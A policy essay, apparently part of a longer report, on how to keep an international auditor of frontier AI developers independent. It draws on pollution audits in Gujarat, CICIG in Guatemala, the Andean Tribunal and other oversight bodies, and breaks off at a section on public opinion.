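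Under the old rules, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that 59 per cent of plants broke the law on particulates in the air, but ordinary audits caught only 7 per cent. The auditors' false figures also clustered suspiciously, with nearly three-quarters of the particulate readings they reported falling just under the limit, where they would satisfy the law without looking implausibly low.

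The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution at the plants that weren't paying them, so the reform changed how the same firms behaved and didn't just attract more honest ones. Some false reporting continued. In the reformed group, auditors still reported 39 per cent of particulate readings as just under the limit, while re-checks put the true share at 14 per cent.

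The plants responded by polluting less. Average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 per cent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The fall was almost entirely in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this pattern by noting that the regulator rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit but often did so when emissions were more than ten times the limit. The size of the fall is less certain than the improvement in reporting, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the estimate dropped to 0.11 standard deviations.

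The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped when the bonuses for accuracy began, which is weaker evidence that the bonuses helped. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment across the state, using software that gives officials and auditors no choice. Plants still pay for their audits, at a fixed price.

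### What carries over to a handful of developers

The most useful lesson for AI is that the developer should not choose, pay or dismiss its auditor. That rule works with six companies as well as with the 473 in Gujarat. Assigning auditors at random would work less well, because frontier AI has very few audit firms and Gujarat had dozens. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, and many of their organisations specialise. Random assignment might send experts on deception to test a model for biological risk. An official could instead choose the team for its skills, as long as the developer has no say.

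Re-checks should be easier than in Gujarat in one respect, because a second team can test an exact copy of the model, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day. But a 20 per cent sample would be too small. If each audit has a one-in-five chance of a re-check, an auditor who falsifies reports on 15 factories has a 96 per cent chance of having at least one of them re-checked (1 − 0.8¹⁵), while an auditor who falsifies one report on one AI model has only a 20 per cent chance. Because there are so few models, the international body could have a second team repeat part of every audit.

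Paying auditors for accuracy is harder to copy in AI. Two chemists who sample the same pipe should get similar numbers, but two teams who test the same model may disagree because one was better at drawing out its abilities. If auditors earned a bonus for matching each other's results, the better team would then lose it. It would be safer to reward auditors for recording results that another team can reproduce, and for finding dangers that others later confirm.

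Gujarat's auditors also had a legal advantage that most AI testers lack. The law required plants to submit to an audit and let the state cut off their electricity if they refused. Even so, about 30 per cent of plants submitted no report in a given year, under both the old and new rules. Better payment rules won't help if a developer can decline the audit, and honest findings may change little if no national authority acts on them.

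### Expertise, jobs and access

A developer can influence its auditor without paying it fees, for example by offering its staff jobs. In 2015 the accounting firm KPMG hired an official from the PCAOB, the American board that inspects audit firms. The official brought confidential information about which KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. Staff still at the board passed on more, in one case while seeking a job at KPMG. KPMG staff used the information to improve their files before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle the SEC's case over this and over cheating in training tests. An AI tester who left for a developer could do similar damage by revealing the test questions.

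The usual safeguard is a cooling-off period, in which departing staff may not work for a company they audited. Few AI specialists would accept a year without income, so the auditor would have to pay them for that year. If staff stay for three years on average and are paid for a year after they leave, the payroll rises by about a third.

A waiting period for people coming from industry would deprive the auditor of even more expertise. Britain's AI Security Institute hired leading staff from Google DeepMind and other developers, which helped it win the companies' trust, according to CEPA. A strict waiting period would have kept many of them out. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent company employees could do narrow technical work under a lead auditor from elsewhere. They would also bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, and require everyone else on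 the team to declare theirs. Former employees of private AI companies can't always sell their shares quickly, so even this modest rule would exclude some good candidates.

Another common rule bars an audit firm from earning more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees from any one client. That can hardly work here, because a firm that divided its time equally among six developers would already get about 17 per cent from each.

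Developers can also treat access as a favour. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften their conclusions to stay on good terms with a company and see its next model. Nobody has shown that this explains any particular finding. But Britain's institute lost its early access to Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without an explanation from Anthropic, so every tester knows it could lose access too. A statutory right of access would remove this fear, but it would make the auditor more dependent on the state that granted it.

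### The industry-funded standards body

The industry-funded body that Hassabis proposed in July 2026 would face all of these pressures. He argues that industry money would pay for the necessary skill and computing power, while a mostly independent board and federal oversight would keep the companies in check. Developers would help write the first tests, but Hassabis wants the body eventually to build its own and keep them secret from the companies.

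This reply has more merit than critics of industry money sometimes allow. An underfunded auditor isn't independent either if it has to borrow the company's computers, run the company's tests and ask the company's engineers what the results mean. The PCAOB gets its money from compulsory fees on companies whose shares trade in the United States, and those companies can't reduce the fee by complaining about an inspection. Gujarat's plants also still pay for their audits. In both cases, who pays and how much is set by law.

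Hassabis's defence has weakened since July, because the version that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning in September has no government oversight. If three companies voluntarily provide most of the budget, any one of them could remove a large part of it by leaving. Independent directors would know this when deciding whether to approve a harsh report. Tom Wheeler of Brookings, a former chair of the US communications regulator, argued in TechCentral that a process limited to companies "solves the companies' problems" and gives governments a way to seem active.

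TechCentral points out that the July plan for government oversight gave no African government a voice in deciding which models reached its market, and that the body would have answered to Washington. Kenya would have had to trust the American government under that plan and American companies under the second version.

AI developers are about to adopt the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the six companies that signed the White House accord in September agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. Each company will apparently choose its own. AI companies get more public attention than a dye factory in Surat, which may make their auditors more careful, but a company can still choose an auditor with a reputation for being more lenient.

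### Company staff in national delegations

Companies can also enter an international body through its member states. At the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that sets rules for shipping, each government decides who sits in its delegation. In 2017 the research group InfluenceMap found that 31 per cent of the countries at a recent meeting of the IMO's environment committee had business interests in their delegations. A private company based in Virginia runs the ship registry of the Marshall Islands and has also represented the country at the IMO.

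Governments have practical reasons to allow this. A small country may have thousands of ships under its flag but few officials who understand marine engines, and the company's experts cost it nothing. The IMO also charges its members largely according to the size of their fleets, so countries with big commercial registries pay some of the highest dues.

Delegations can change their positions when politicians take an interest. In 2015 the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, Tony deBrum, went to London to demand a climate target for shipping. He failed that year, but his country kept campaigning, and in 2018 the IMO agreed to aim for at least a 50 per cent cut in emissions by 2050.

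An AI body would face the same temptation, because many of its members have almost nobody who has tested a frontier model. A developer might offer to lend such a country an expert for a meeting on testing standards. States could require delegates to declare their employer, their shareholdings and who paid for their trip, and could bar company employees from voting or speaking for a country. The body would then need to fund independent advisers for poorer members, because delegations such as Kenya's would otherwise be badly prepared.

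### How powerful states get their way

Governments can openly pressure an international body. In October 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization voted 57 to 49 to postpone a new climate agreement for a year, after the US government had threatened the agreement's supporters with tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees. Because the threats were public, observers could see the US government's role and blame or credit it for the delay.

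Quiet pressure is harder to resist. In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), the political scientist Randall Stone argues that international bodies have both formal and informal rules. The formal rules usually apply and give weaker states a reasonable share of influence, but a powerful state uses informal channels to override those rules when its important interests are at stake. Weaker states accept this because the powerful state could otherwise leave, and the body is worth more to them with that state as a member. In Stone's main case, the IMF, the US government has used its contacts with senior staff to get easier treatment for countries it cares about. It seldom needs a formal vote because staff know what it would dislike before they write a proposal.

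The World Bank's *Doing Business* report shows how this can affect data that look purely technical. It ranked countries each year by how easy their rules made it to run a company. In 2017 the Bank was asking its members for more capital, and Chinese officials had complained about their country's rank. The law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank later hired to investigate, found that staff had put China 85th in a draft of the next edition. The Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, and aides to its president pressed the team to look again. The team changed several data points, which moved China up to 78th, its rank the year before. Georgieva, who was leading the IMF by the time the findings came out, denied wrongdoing, and the IMF's board kept her in the post. The Bank ended the report in September 2021.

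Its replacement, Business Ready, publishes the underlying data and code so that outsiders can recalculate the scores. An AI auditor can't fully copy this safeguard, because publishing its biological tests would help criminals and let developers train models to pass them. It could instead lock its preliminary score and reasons in a record that member states can inspect later, and log every change along with the name of the person who requested it. Staff would probably become more cautious about what they wrote down, but managers would also be more reluctant to ask for a better score.

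The UN's weapons inspections in Iraq went wrong in another way. The UN Special Commission, which began work in 1991, had few experts of its own and borrowed most of them from governments that kept paying their salaries. It also needed those governments' intelligence services to find hidden weapons, and by the later 1990s it was intercepting Iraqi communications with their help. The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and didn't return for almost four years. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the US government had used the inspections to spy on Iraq's military for its own purposes, partly without the commission's knowledge. Iraq's government had obstructed the inspectors from the start, but its accusation that they were spies was now partly true.

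The commission that replaced it hired inspectors on UN contracts and paid them from Iraqi oil revenue. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but gave them none in return. In early 2003 his reports did not support the American case for war, despite heavy pressure, so the reform did protect the inspectors' judgment. But it also gave governments less reason to share what they knew, and Blix had to ask them publicly for better information.

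An AI auditor would be attractive to spies because its staff would learn how to get around a model's safeguards and which unknown software flaws the model had found. An intelligence agency could use both in its own attacks. Chinese and American officials would each assume that testers on loan from the other's government were reporting home. The auditor should therefore employ its inspectors directly and bar any government's staff from taking away notes or equipment. Direct employment would exclude some of the best specialists in pathogens and cyberattacks, who work for governments and can't easily leave.

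Stone's theory also suggests a limit to these safeguards. The United States needs a shared auditor less than most countries do, and it might not join if the rules gave it no influence when its vital interests were at stake. States could let it delay a finding if it did so in writing and only for a limited time, the same terms as a presidential veto over tests. This concession would be unattractive, but safer than quiet pressure on the auditor's staff.

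### The auditor's own interests

The staff of an international body have interests too. A wider mandate brings them bigger budgets and more interesting work. Bradford and colleagues give the example of free movement in the European Union. EU judges used brief, cryptic treaty language to strengthen people's right to move between countries, often in cases that the European Commission brought against member states. Governments had made the court and the Commission independent so that no country could use them against another. Decades later, anger about free movement helped turn British voters against the EU.

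An AI auditor could similarly expand its work from biological weapons to job losses or political bias, where citizens disagree far more about what counts as harm. To prevent this, states could give it a closed list of risks to test for. But new dangers appear quickly in AI, so staff should be able to test for an unlisted risk for up to a year. Testing would then stop unless a majority of members voted to add the risk to the list. The auditor would sometimes have to drop useful work, but requiring unanimity would be worse, because a home state could veto any new test its companies disliked.

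Staff may also hide their own mistakes. In October 2010 UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, where it killed about 10,000 people. Scientists soon traced it to the peacekeepers' camp, but the UN rejected the victims' claims for compensation in 2013, and the Secretary-General didn't apologise until December 2016. An auditor that had passed a model would have a similar reason to play down evidence that the model was dangerous.

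Outside reviewers can help if they don't report to the people they review. The IMF has had an independent evaluation office since 2001. In 2011 the office found that groupthink had kept the Fund from warning about the financial crisis, and that some staff had felt unable to criticise its largest members. But this report came more than two years after the crash. Aviation offers a faster model. In 1975 the United States separated its accident investigators from the transport department so that they could criticise the regulator. States could set up a small team to investigate serious AI incidents, with its own budget and direct access to the auditor's files, although it would compete with the auditor for the same few experts.

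### Choosing among the safeguards

Most safeguards reduce one party's influence by giving another party more.

| Safeguard | Whose influence it reduces | Whose influence it may increase | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy on all developers, fixed by law | Any single developer | Whoever collects the money or approves the budget | Legislatures must pass what critics will call a tax |
| Rotation of audit teams | The developer being audited | Company engineers, who must explain the system to newcomers | Lost knowledge of complicated systems |
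| Inspection teams of mixed nationality | Any single state | The managers who choose the teams | More security checks and more ways for secrets to leak |
| Budgets fixed for several years | The largest contributors | The auditor's staff | Slower correction of waste or drift |
| Cooling-off periods | Developers as future employers | Governments and universities that supply staff instead | Paid leave and fewer candidates |
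| Published conflicts of interest | Anyone with hidden ties | Nobody in particular | Less privacy, and possibly false reassurance |

Rotation is the least promising of these for AI. Gujarat barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but false reports were still routine because each new auditor depended on the plant in the same way. Only a few teams would be capable of auditing frontier AI, so developers would also soon learn which one was coming next.

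Publishing conflicts of interest is easy, but it can't replace the other rules. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, volunteers guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more if the guess was too high. When the advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the volunteers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. A register of interests is most useful if someone can remove an auditor over a conflict it lists.

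Inspection teams drawn from several countries make it harder for one government to spy or suppress a finding, because inspectors from the other countries would see it happen. But these teams may need to include people from rival states, which voters could dislike.

The levy does the most to free the auditor from the companies, but an auditor funded this way can still face political pressure, as the PCAOB has. The firms it inspects can't cut off its funding, but the SEC approves its budget and can dismiss its board. The SEC removed the chair in 2021, and in 2025, after a change of president, the next chair resigned at the SEC's request. That same year, Republicans in Congress tried to abolish the board.

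An international levy would need more than one collector. Suppose the auditor costs $100 million a year, somewhat more than Britain spends on its institute, and developers have worldwide sales of $100 billion. A levy of 0.1 per cent of sales would cover the cost. If the US government collected it from the companies' headquarters, it could withhold almost all the money. If each member state collected it on sales within its borders, and Americans accounted for 40 per cent of sales, the US government could withhold only $40 million, and a reserve of that size would cover the shortfall for a year. This plan would give the European Union more influence, so the rate would need to be fixed for five years to stop the EU from bargaining over it each time an audit went badly for a European company.

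## Working with national agencies, courts and civic groups

An auditor with its own staff and a secure budget still couldn't fine a developer or stop a release. It would depend on people inside each country who have their own reasons to use its work. A regulator can tell it about an incident that a company kept quiet. Lawyers can put its report before a judge, and legislators can ask a minister why nothing has happened since. If enough people do this, a government that ignores the auditor starts to face political pressure at home.

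### How domestic groups make governments keep promises

Dai (2005), in *Why Comply?*, turned this idea into a formal model. An international agreement helps some groups in a country and harms others, so the government faces pressure from both sides. In the model, whether the government complies depends on how much each group can hurt it at an election and how much each group knows about what the government is doing. An international body without enforcement power can do little about the groups' electoral influence, but it can keep them better informed by publishing what it finds.

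Suppose a government would gain 3 points at the next election by letting a developer skip an agreed test, because the company's workers and investors would be grateful. It would lose 5 points among voters who care about the test, but only if they find out. If the chance of that is 50 per cent, the expected loss is 2.5 points, which is less than the gain, so the government lets the developer skip the test. If an auditor's public reports raise the chance to 80 per cent, the expected loss is 4 points and the government enforces the test.

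Dai's real-world case is the European agreements on acid rain. A shared monitoring programme estimates how much sulphur each country emits and how much of it falls on neighbouring countries, so environmental groups have figures that don't come from their own government. Those groups already existed, and their members could see dead fish and dying trees, whereas hardly anyone would notice a skipped test of an AI model. An AI auditor's information would therefore be more useful than the acid rain figures, but fewer organised groups are ready to use it. Companies that lose from compliance also mobilise, as Stephen Chaudoin argues in a working paper discussed on the political science blog Duck of Minerva (2013).

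The largest body of evidence on domestic mobilisation comes from human rights treaties, which other states almost never enforce. Earlier statistical studies had found no improvement in countries that ratified them. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), the political scientist Beth Simmons argued that those studies had missed effects concentrated in certain countries, because people demand their treaty rights when they have something to gain and a fair chance of success. Citizens of stable democracies already have most of these rights and citizens of stable autocracies have little hope of getting them, so the treaties should matter most in countries between the two. Simmons found this pattern for torture, fair trials, women's rights and children's rights. She added case studies of campaigns in Chile, Israel, Japan and Colombia, because correlations alone can't show that anybody used the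 treaties. Neither method fully rules out the possibility that governments about to improve anyway were more likely to ratify.

This finding is awkward for an AI auditor because its two main home states, the United States and China, are a long-established democracy and a stable autocracy. The prospects for mobilisation in the United States may be better than the finding suggests. Simmons expects little mobilisation in democracies because their citizens already have what the treaty promises, but Americans have no federal law that makes developers test frontier models. The theory provides no similar grounds for optimism about China.

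In a survey described in *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Simmons (2012) also tested whether people care that a promise is legally binding. The survey asked whether the government should limit psychological abuse of detainees even if it made intelligence harder to collect. Half the respondents also read that their country had ratified a treaty forbidding such abuse. Reading this raised the share who answered yes from 56 to 67 per cent in the United States and from 37 to 50 per cent in Colombia. Most of the respondents were academics and students, many of them at international relations conferences, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary voters. It is more relevant to the officials and advocates an auditor would work with.

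In later research with Zachary Elkins and Tom Ginsburg, Simmons found that countries that ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights later wrote constitutions closer to its text. They also found that the treaty and the constitution helped protect rights, both separately and together. Countries that join an AI agreement could similarly write the auditor's standard into a national statute. A citizen could then sue under domestic law, and the judge would not have to decide what an international body may require.

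### The commission against impunity in Guatemala

The International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala (CICIG in Spanish) went further than any human rights treaty by putting foreign investigators to work inside the country's own courts from 2007 to 2019.

Guatemala's civil war ended in 1996, but networks of former soldiers and intelligence officers survived it. They moved into smuggling and corruption, and bribed or threatened anyone who investigated them. Local campaigners proposed an international commission, and in 2003 the government and the UN agreed on one that could bring its own prosecutions. The Constitutional Court struck the plan down in 2004 because Guatemala's constitution lets only the public prosecutor bring criminal cases.

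The negotiators then found a procedure in Guatemalan law that lets victims and organisations with an interest in a crime join the prosecution as private parties, submit evidence and appeal against the public prosecutor's decisions. The new agreement, signed in December 2006, gave CICIG that standing along with wide powers to investigate. *Institutional Design, Prosecutorial Independence, and Accountability* (Michel, 2021) explains that judges knew how to handle the procedure because human rights lawyers had used it for years. The UN Secretary-General chose CICIG's commissioner and foreign donors funded it, but a Guatemalan prosecutor had to open each case and a Guatemalan judge decided it.

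CICIG therefore needed prosecutors it could trust. It helped set up a special unit in the attorney general's office, later called FECI, and picked and trained its staff. CICIG's first commissioner, Carlos Castresana, told Reinold (*How to ‘make law count’*, 2023) that he could not find a serving police officer who passed a lie-detector test, so CICIG recruited 100 cadets who had not yet had the chance to become corrupt. The 15 prosecutors it selected took the test every month. Foreign and local staff learned from each other by working on the same cases.

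The European Union's rule of law mission in Kosovo, EULEX, had much greater powers than CICIG but did worse. From 2008 it could prosecute and judge cases itself and overrule local courts. It had up to 3,000 staff and an annual budget of $100–120 million, compared with about 175 staff and $12–15 million for CICIG. U4's *Comparing peer-based anti-corruption missions in Kosovo and Guatemala* argues that these powers became a handicap, because EULEX's judges could clear their caseload without local colleagues and so had little reason to train them. By 2018 only 24 per cent of Kosovans supported the mission. Kosovo was also a harder place to work, since few of the foreign staff spoke Albanian or Serbian and five EU members didn't recognise the country. The comparison still suggests that limited powers can strengthen an international body if they force it to make local allies.

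CICIG's biggest case came in April 2015, when it and the prosecutors exposed a fraud ring in the customs service. Mass protests followed, and by September President Otto Pérez Molina and his vice president had resigned and faced charges. Over twelve years, CICIG's investigations led to 1,540 indictments in 120 cases, according to Call and Hallock (2020), in *Too Much Success?*. About 400 of those indicted had been convicted by the time CICIG closed. International Crisis Group's *Saving Guatemala’s Fight Against Crime and Impunity* (2018) credits it with helping to bring down the murder rate, though the size of the effect is very uncertain. Two estimates, made by comparing Guatemala with a statistical model of the country without CICIG, were 4,500 and 18,000 fewer murders.

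Guatemalans trusted CICIG more than any other institution in the country, and Call and Hallock report that its support never fell below 70 per cent in its final years. It is less clear whether that trust spread to the state. Michel cites surveys in which confidence in the public prosecutor and the Constitutional Court rose during CICIG's time. In *Untouchable Forces*, Matanock and Garbiras-Díaz (2020) ran an experiment in which they described a criminal case to Guatemalans and varied who investigated it. People who read that CICIG was involved were more confident that the culprits would be identified and convicted. But their view of the state's own security institutions hardly changed, and hearing about a successful CICIG made them somewhat less likely to think that the state should be the one to deal with crime. These results don't necessarily conflict, because years of joint convictions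 might build trust that one short text can't, and the surveys can't separate CICIG's influence from everything else that happened in those years. For an AI auditor, the experiment suggests that a good reputation won't automatically extend to the national regulator that has to act on its findings.

### Why a popular commission lost

Jimmy Morales won the presidency in 2015 by campaigning against corruption. Prosecutors then charged his brother and son with fraud, and a court acquitted them in 2019. In August 2017, CICIG asked for Morales's own immunity to be lifted over campaign money. Morales declared the commissioner, Iván Velásquez, unwelcome in the country. In 2018 Morales announced that he would not renew CICIG's mandate, and it closed in September 2019.

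Researchers disagree about which cause mattered most. Call and Hallock emphasise CICIG's success, which gave formerly opposed politicians and business leaders a common threat. Castresana had kept the big business families on his side, and some of Reinold's interviewees said he did so by leaving them alone. When Velásquez began to investigate the families' illegal campaign donations, they asked him how far he would go. He said he would go as far as the evidence led, and they sided with the president.

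Others point to the loss of American support to explain CICIG's end. *Backlash against State Strengthening Reforms* (2022) concludes that the domestic coalition was too poor and fragile to replace foreign backing when it faded. The events of 2015 support this view. CICIG also threatened Pérez Molina that spring, but he renewed its mandate under heavy pressure from Washington, and after his arrest he said he regretted it. In 2018 the Trump administration applied no such pressure. Guatemalan business leaders had by then lobbied against CICIG in Washington, so domestic opposition was partly responsible for the loss of American support.

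Similar commissions in Honduras and El Salvador help to separate the two explanations. The Global Anticorruption Blog reports that both closed after their investigations got close to the sitting government. El Salvador's ended in 2021, even though Joe Biden had replaced Trump and made Central American corruption a priority again. This suggests that the threat to the people in power is the more basic cause, and that foreign pressure can delay a commission's end but not prevent it. However, there are only three cases, and the Honduran and Salvadoran commissions had a weaker sponsor, the Organization of American States.

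Weak local capacity explains what happened after the expulsion, though it doesn't explain the expulsion itself well. Outside FECI and a few special courts, Guatemala's prosecutors and police had changed little. CICIG staff admitted to Reinold that they had no proper exit plan because they had expected to stay much longer. More than half of the staff were Guatemalans, who lacked their foreign colleagues' legal immunity, and many faced lawsuits and harassment after 2019. The attorney general dismissed FECI's head in 2021, and he fled the country. Under his replacement, the unit that CICIG had built went to court in 2023 to suspend the party of Bernardo Arévalo, an anti-corruption candidate for president. Arévalo still won the election, which gave voters their first chance to act on the opinions they had earlier expressed in polls.

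CICIG was also an easy target because its mandate lasted only two years at a time and both sides had to agree to each renewal. Taylor (2017), in *Lessons From Guatemala’s Commission Against Impunity*, had recommended terms of four or five years, fully funded in advance, with renewal dates that don't coincide with elections. Michel reasonably asks whether a commission with a long future to protect would have been as bold.

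The Global Anticorruption Blog advises anticorruption bodies to leave the sitting government alone until they have built up support. That may be sensible for prosecutors who can choose among hundreds of corrupt officials, but it would be bad advice for an AI auditor, which would have about six developers to examine and could hardly skip the largest. The auditor could instead publish a fixed order of audits years ahead, so that no company or government could plausibly say it had been singled out.

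### Trademark offices and the Andean Tribunal

CICIG's partners made powerful enemies. The Andean Tribunal of Justice, the court of a South American trade bloc, built a less dramatic alliance that has lasted much longer.

The Andean Tribunal is a copy of the EU's Court of Justice. A national judge with a case that involves Andean law pauses it, sends the legal question to the Tribunal, and then uses the answer to decide the case. Helfer, Alter and Guerzovich, in *Islands of Effective International Adjudication*, counted more than 1,400 rulings by 2009, which made the Tribunal the third busiest international court in the world. They had expected little from it, because the member states have weak courts and the trade bloc is widely considered a failure. But over 90 per cent of the questions from national judges concerned trademarks and patents, and in that one field governments, judges and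 companies mostly followed the rules.

The main reason was the national patent and trademark offices that member states created or rebuilt in the 1990s. These offices had no established practices to defend, and some had their own income from application fees. Their staff were specialists with career prospects abroad. The Tribunal gave them the detailed answers they needed to routine questions, such as whether two brand names are similar enough to confuse shoppers. An official in Peru told Helfer and colleagues that her office waited for the Tribunal's rulings and applied them as soon as they arrived.

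Private lawyers complained that the Tribunal kept repeating itself, sometimes pasting in whole paragraphs. But national judges had been reluctant to give up authority to a foreign court, and hundreds of nearly identical, uncontroversial answers got them used to sending it questions. Local businesses also had a stake, since domestic firms filed more than half of trademark applications, although foreign firms filed 85 to 95 per cent of those for patents. In Bogotá, the number of law firms specialising in intellectual property grew from about five to twenty in ten years.

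With the Tribunal's support, national offices refused to bend Andean rules when the US government and large drug companies pressed them to. Even after Venezuela left the bloc in 2006, its judges and trademark office kept applying the Andean rules.

The success never spread to customs or taxes. Governments had left loopholes in those rules, the Tribunal interpreted the rules timidly, and the older agencies in charge had their own established practices. Alter and Helfer found in a 2017 chapter, also titled *Islands of Effective International Adjudication*, that the Tribunal was still effective only in intellectual property.

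An AI auditor could create the same kind of habit. A health regulator in Kenya that has to decide whether hospitals may use a model could ask the auditor a technical question, such as whether the latest update weakened the model's safeguards. The auditor would answer within 30 days, and the regulator would make the decision. After a few hundred such answers, officials in many countries would rely on the service and complain if a minister tried to end it. The comparison is limited because no trademark case put a president at risk of prison, as CICIG's customs case did. A finding against a leading American model would be closer to the customs case. The auditor would at least already have allies from its routine work, though they might not support it then.

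### Possible partners for an AI auditor

The existing network of national institutes is the obvious place to start, but its members answer to governments that may come to oppose the auditor. Other organisations could also use the auditor's findings.

| Partner | What it could do for the auditor | What it would gain | How opponents could attack the tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| National testing institute | Repeat tests and pass on incident reports | Results for models it had no time to test | It hands security secrets to foreigners |
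| Sector regulator, such as a medicines agency | Act on findings within its own field | Evidence it could not afford to produce | Outsiders are writing national rules |
| Legislative committee | Question ministers and defend the budget | Facts that come from neither the ministry nor the company | A foreign body is lobbying lawmakers |
| US state government | Share incident reports and enforce state law | Testing skills that few states have | The state is running its own foreign policy |
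| Trade union | Report problems that staff see at work | Evidence for bargaining over safety | Foreigners are helping to block new technology |
| University | Supply specialists and check the auditor's methods | Data and access for research | It is a channel for foreign money or spying |
| Insurer | Charge more to cover a model that failed | Better information for setting prices | A foreign standard is raising costs for business |

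Sector regulators look like the most promising allies because, like the Andean trademark offices, they make many small decisions and need technical answers. Few of them can test a frontier model. Insurers are less obvious allies, but they have a good record and are hard to portray as enemies of business. In the 1890s, American fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories because they needed to know which electrical goods would cause fires.

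Unions and consumer groups can use legal procedures that an international body can't easily use. In the United States, any interested person may petition a federal agency to make or change a rule, and the agency has to respond. An American consumer group could attach the auditor's report to its petition. The auditor would provide the evidence and a local party would bring the case, much as in the Guatemalan trials involving CICIG. In the European Union, the AI Act lets a panel of independent scientists send the Commission a formal alert about a dangerous general-purpose model, and the auditor could give its results to that panel.

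American states have useful powers over AI developers, but their legal position is weak. Under a California law in force since January 2026, large developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. But in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Constitution forbids states to make agreements with foreign powers without the consent of Congress. The first Trump administration sued California under that clause in 2019 over the carbon market the state shares with Quebec, but lost in the trial court the next year, partly because either side could leave the arrangement at any time. A state could probably use a similar argument to defend a loose, non-binding arrangement to exchange reports with the auditor.

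The auditor would have fewer openings in China, where foreign non-profit groups have had to find an official sponsor and register with the police since 2017. Its partners would mostly be universities and laboratories that already have the government's approval. They could help with test methods and translation, but they couldn't publicly press the government to comply.

### Accusations of foreign influence

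The auditor's domestic partners would face accusations of foreign influence, which opponents of AI regulation in the United States have already made. On 21 November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the attorney general about possible illegal foreign influence on American AI policy. He named the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research non-profit, and pointed out that it had not registered as a foreign agent. Researchers from the centre had helped to write the 2023 proposal for an International AI Organization. Cruz sent the letter the same week the Biden administration hosted the first meeting of the international network of institutes in San Francisco.

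The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 applies to people who try to influence American policy or opinion at the request or under the direction of a foreign government or organisation. Merely working with foreigners doesn't trigger it. But a union that lobbied Congress at the request of a Geneva-based auditor, using the auditor's money, could well have to register. A letter invoking the act can also do damage without a court case, because a university's lawyers may read it and decide that a joint testing project isn't worth the trouble.

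In a dispute over online speech rather than AI, the US government has gone beyond sending letters. In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the country, including a former EU commissioner and the heads of groups that track hate and false information online. It accused them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. The groups had gathered evidence that regulators could use against American companies, which is what an AI auditor would want its partners to do.

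These accusations aren't always cynical. An international body that paid local groups to campaign for its own powers would be interfering in politics, and voters would be right to object. The auditor's best protection is to pay partners for technical work, such as running a test, and never for advocacy. It should also publish every contract and payment, and give its findings to all sides at the same time. A partner could then truthfully say that it asks the auditor for evidence and takes no instructions from it. This may convince a judge or a cautious university, but it won't convince a determined opponent. Kenyan politicians, for instance, won votes by running against the International Criminal Court, whose prosecutor they had not been able to influence.

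### Building a coalition and handing over work

The auditor should choose partners that would each lose something different if it closed. CICIG, the UN-backed anti-corruption commission in Guatemala, had the support of human rights groups, students and indigenous organisations, but they mostly wanted the same thing from it and had little money. A coalition that also included hospital buyers, insurers and a medicines regulator would be harder to dismiss as a single political camp, and politicians who ignore activists would listen to some of its members.

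An auditor should not treat any partner leniently in return for support. Business families backed CICIG while it left them alone, but that kind of support disappears once the body investigates its backers. Microsoft or Google might well offer to defend an auditor that had so far tested only their competitors. Partners that use the auditor's findings are safer to rely on than those that hope to avoid being the subject of them.

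The auditor should seek balanced support across political parties from the start. CICIG once had strong support from both parties in Washington, but by 2021 one of Reinold's interviewees joked that Guatemala's main opposition party was the US Democratic Party. An ally tied to one party is useful only while that party governs. In the United States, the auditor should brief the senior Republican and the senior Democrat on each committee together. If it agrees to exchange reports with California, it should offer Texas the same terms, and it should be wary if only one of them accepts in a given year. Some imbalance may be unavoidable if one party's leaders oppose international oversight on principle. Regulators, insurers and standards engineers would then matter more, because they keep their jobs when the government changes.

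The auditor should plan its handover to national institutes before it begins work in a country. Unlike CICIG, which was meant to leave eventually, an AI auditor would stay, but it could still pass routine testing to the institutes as they become capable of it. For example, it could run the first audits itself with local staff present, then run them jointly, and after perhaps three years repeat only a sample of the institutes' audits.

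FECI's later history shows the danger of training a single unit, because whoever appoints its head gets control of everything the foreigners built. The auditor should spread the skills among an institute, a regulator and at least one university, so that a hostile government would have to take over all of them. It should also keep copies of test records outside the country, as far as the home state's security rules allow. Local employees need the same legal protection for their official work as foreign ones, and it should continue after the auditor leaves. Without it, the people who know most about the home state's developers will be thinking about lawsuits while they write up their findings, though politicians will call the protection a privilege.

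## What citizens say they want from AI oversight

Pollsters have often asked the public about AI oversight since 2024, but mostly whether anyone should check powerful systems. Few have asked whether an international body should do the checking, so politicians who attack that body's privileges or defend its budget will be guessing what voters think of it.

### Support for independent checks

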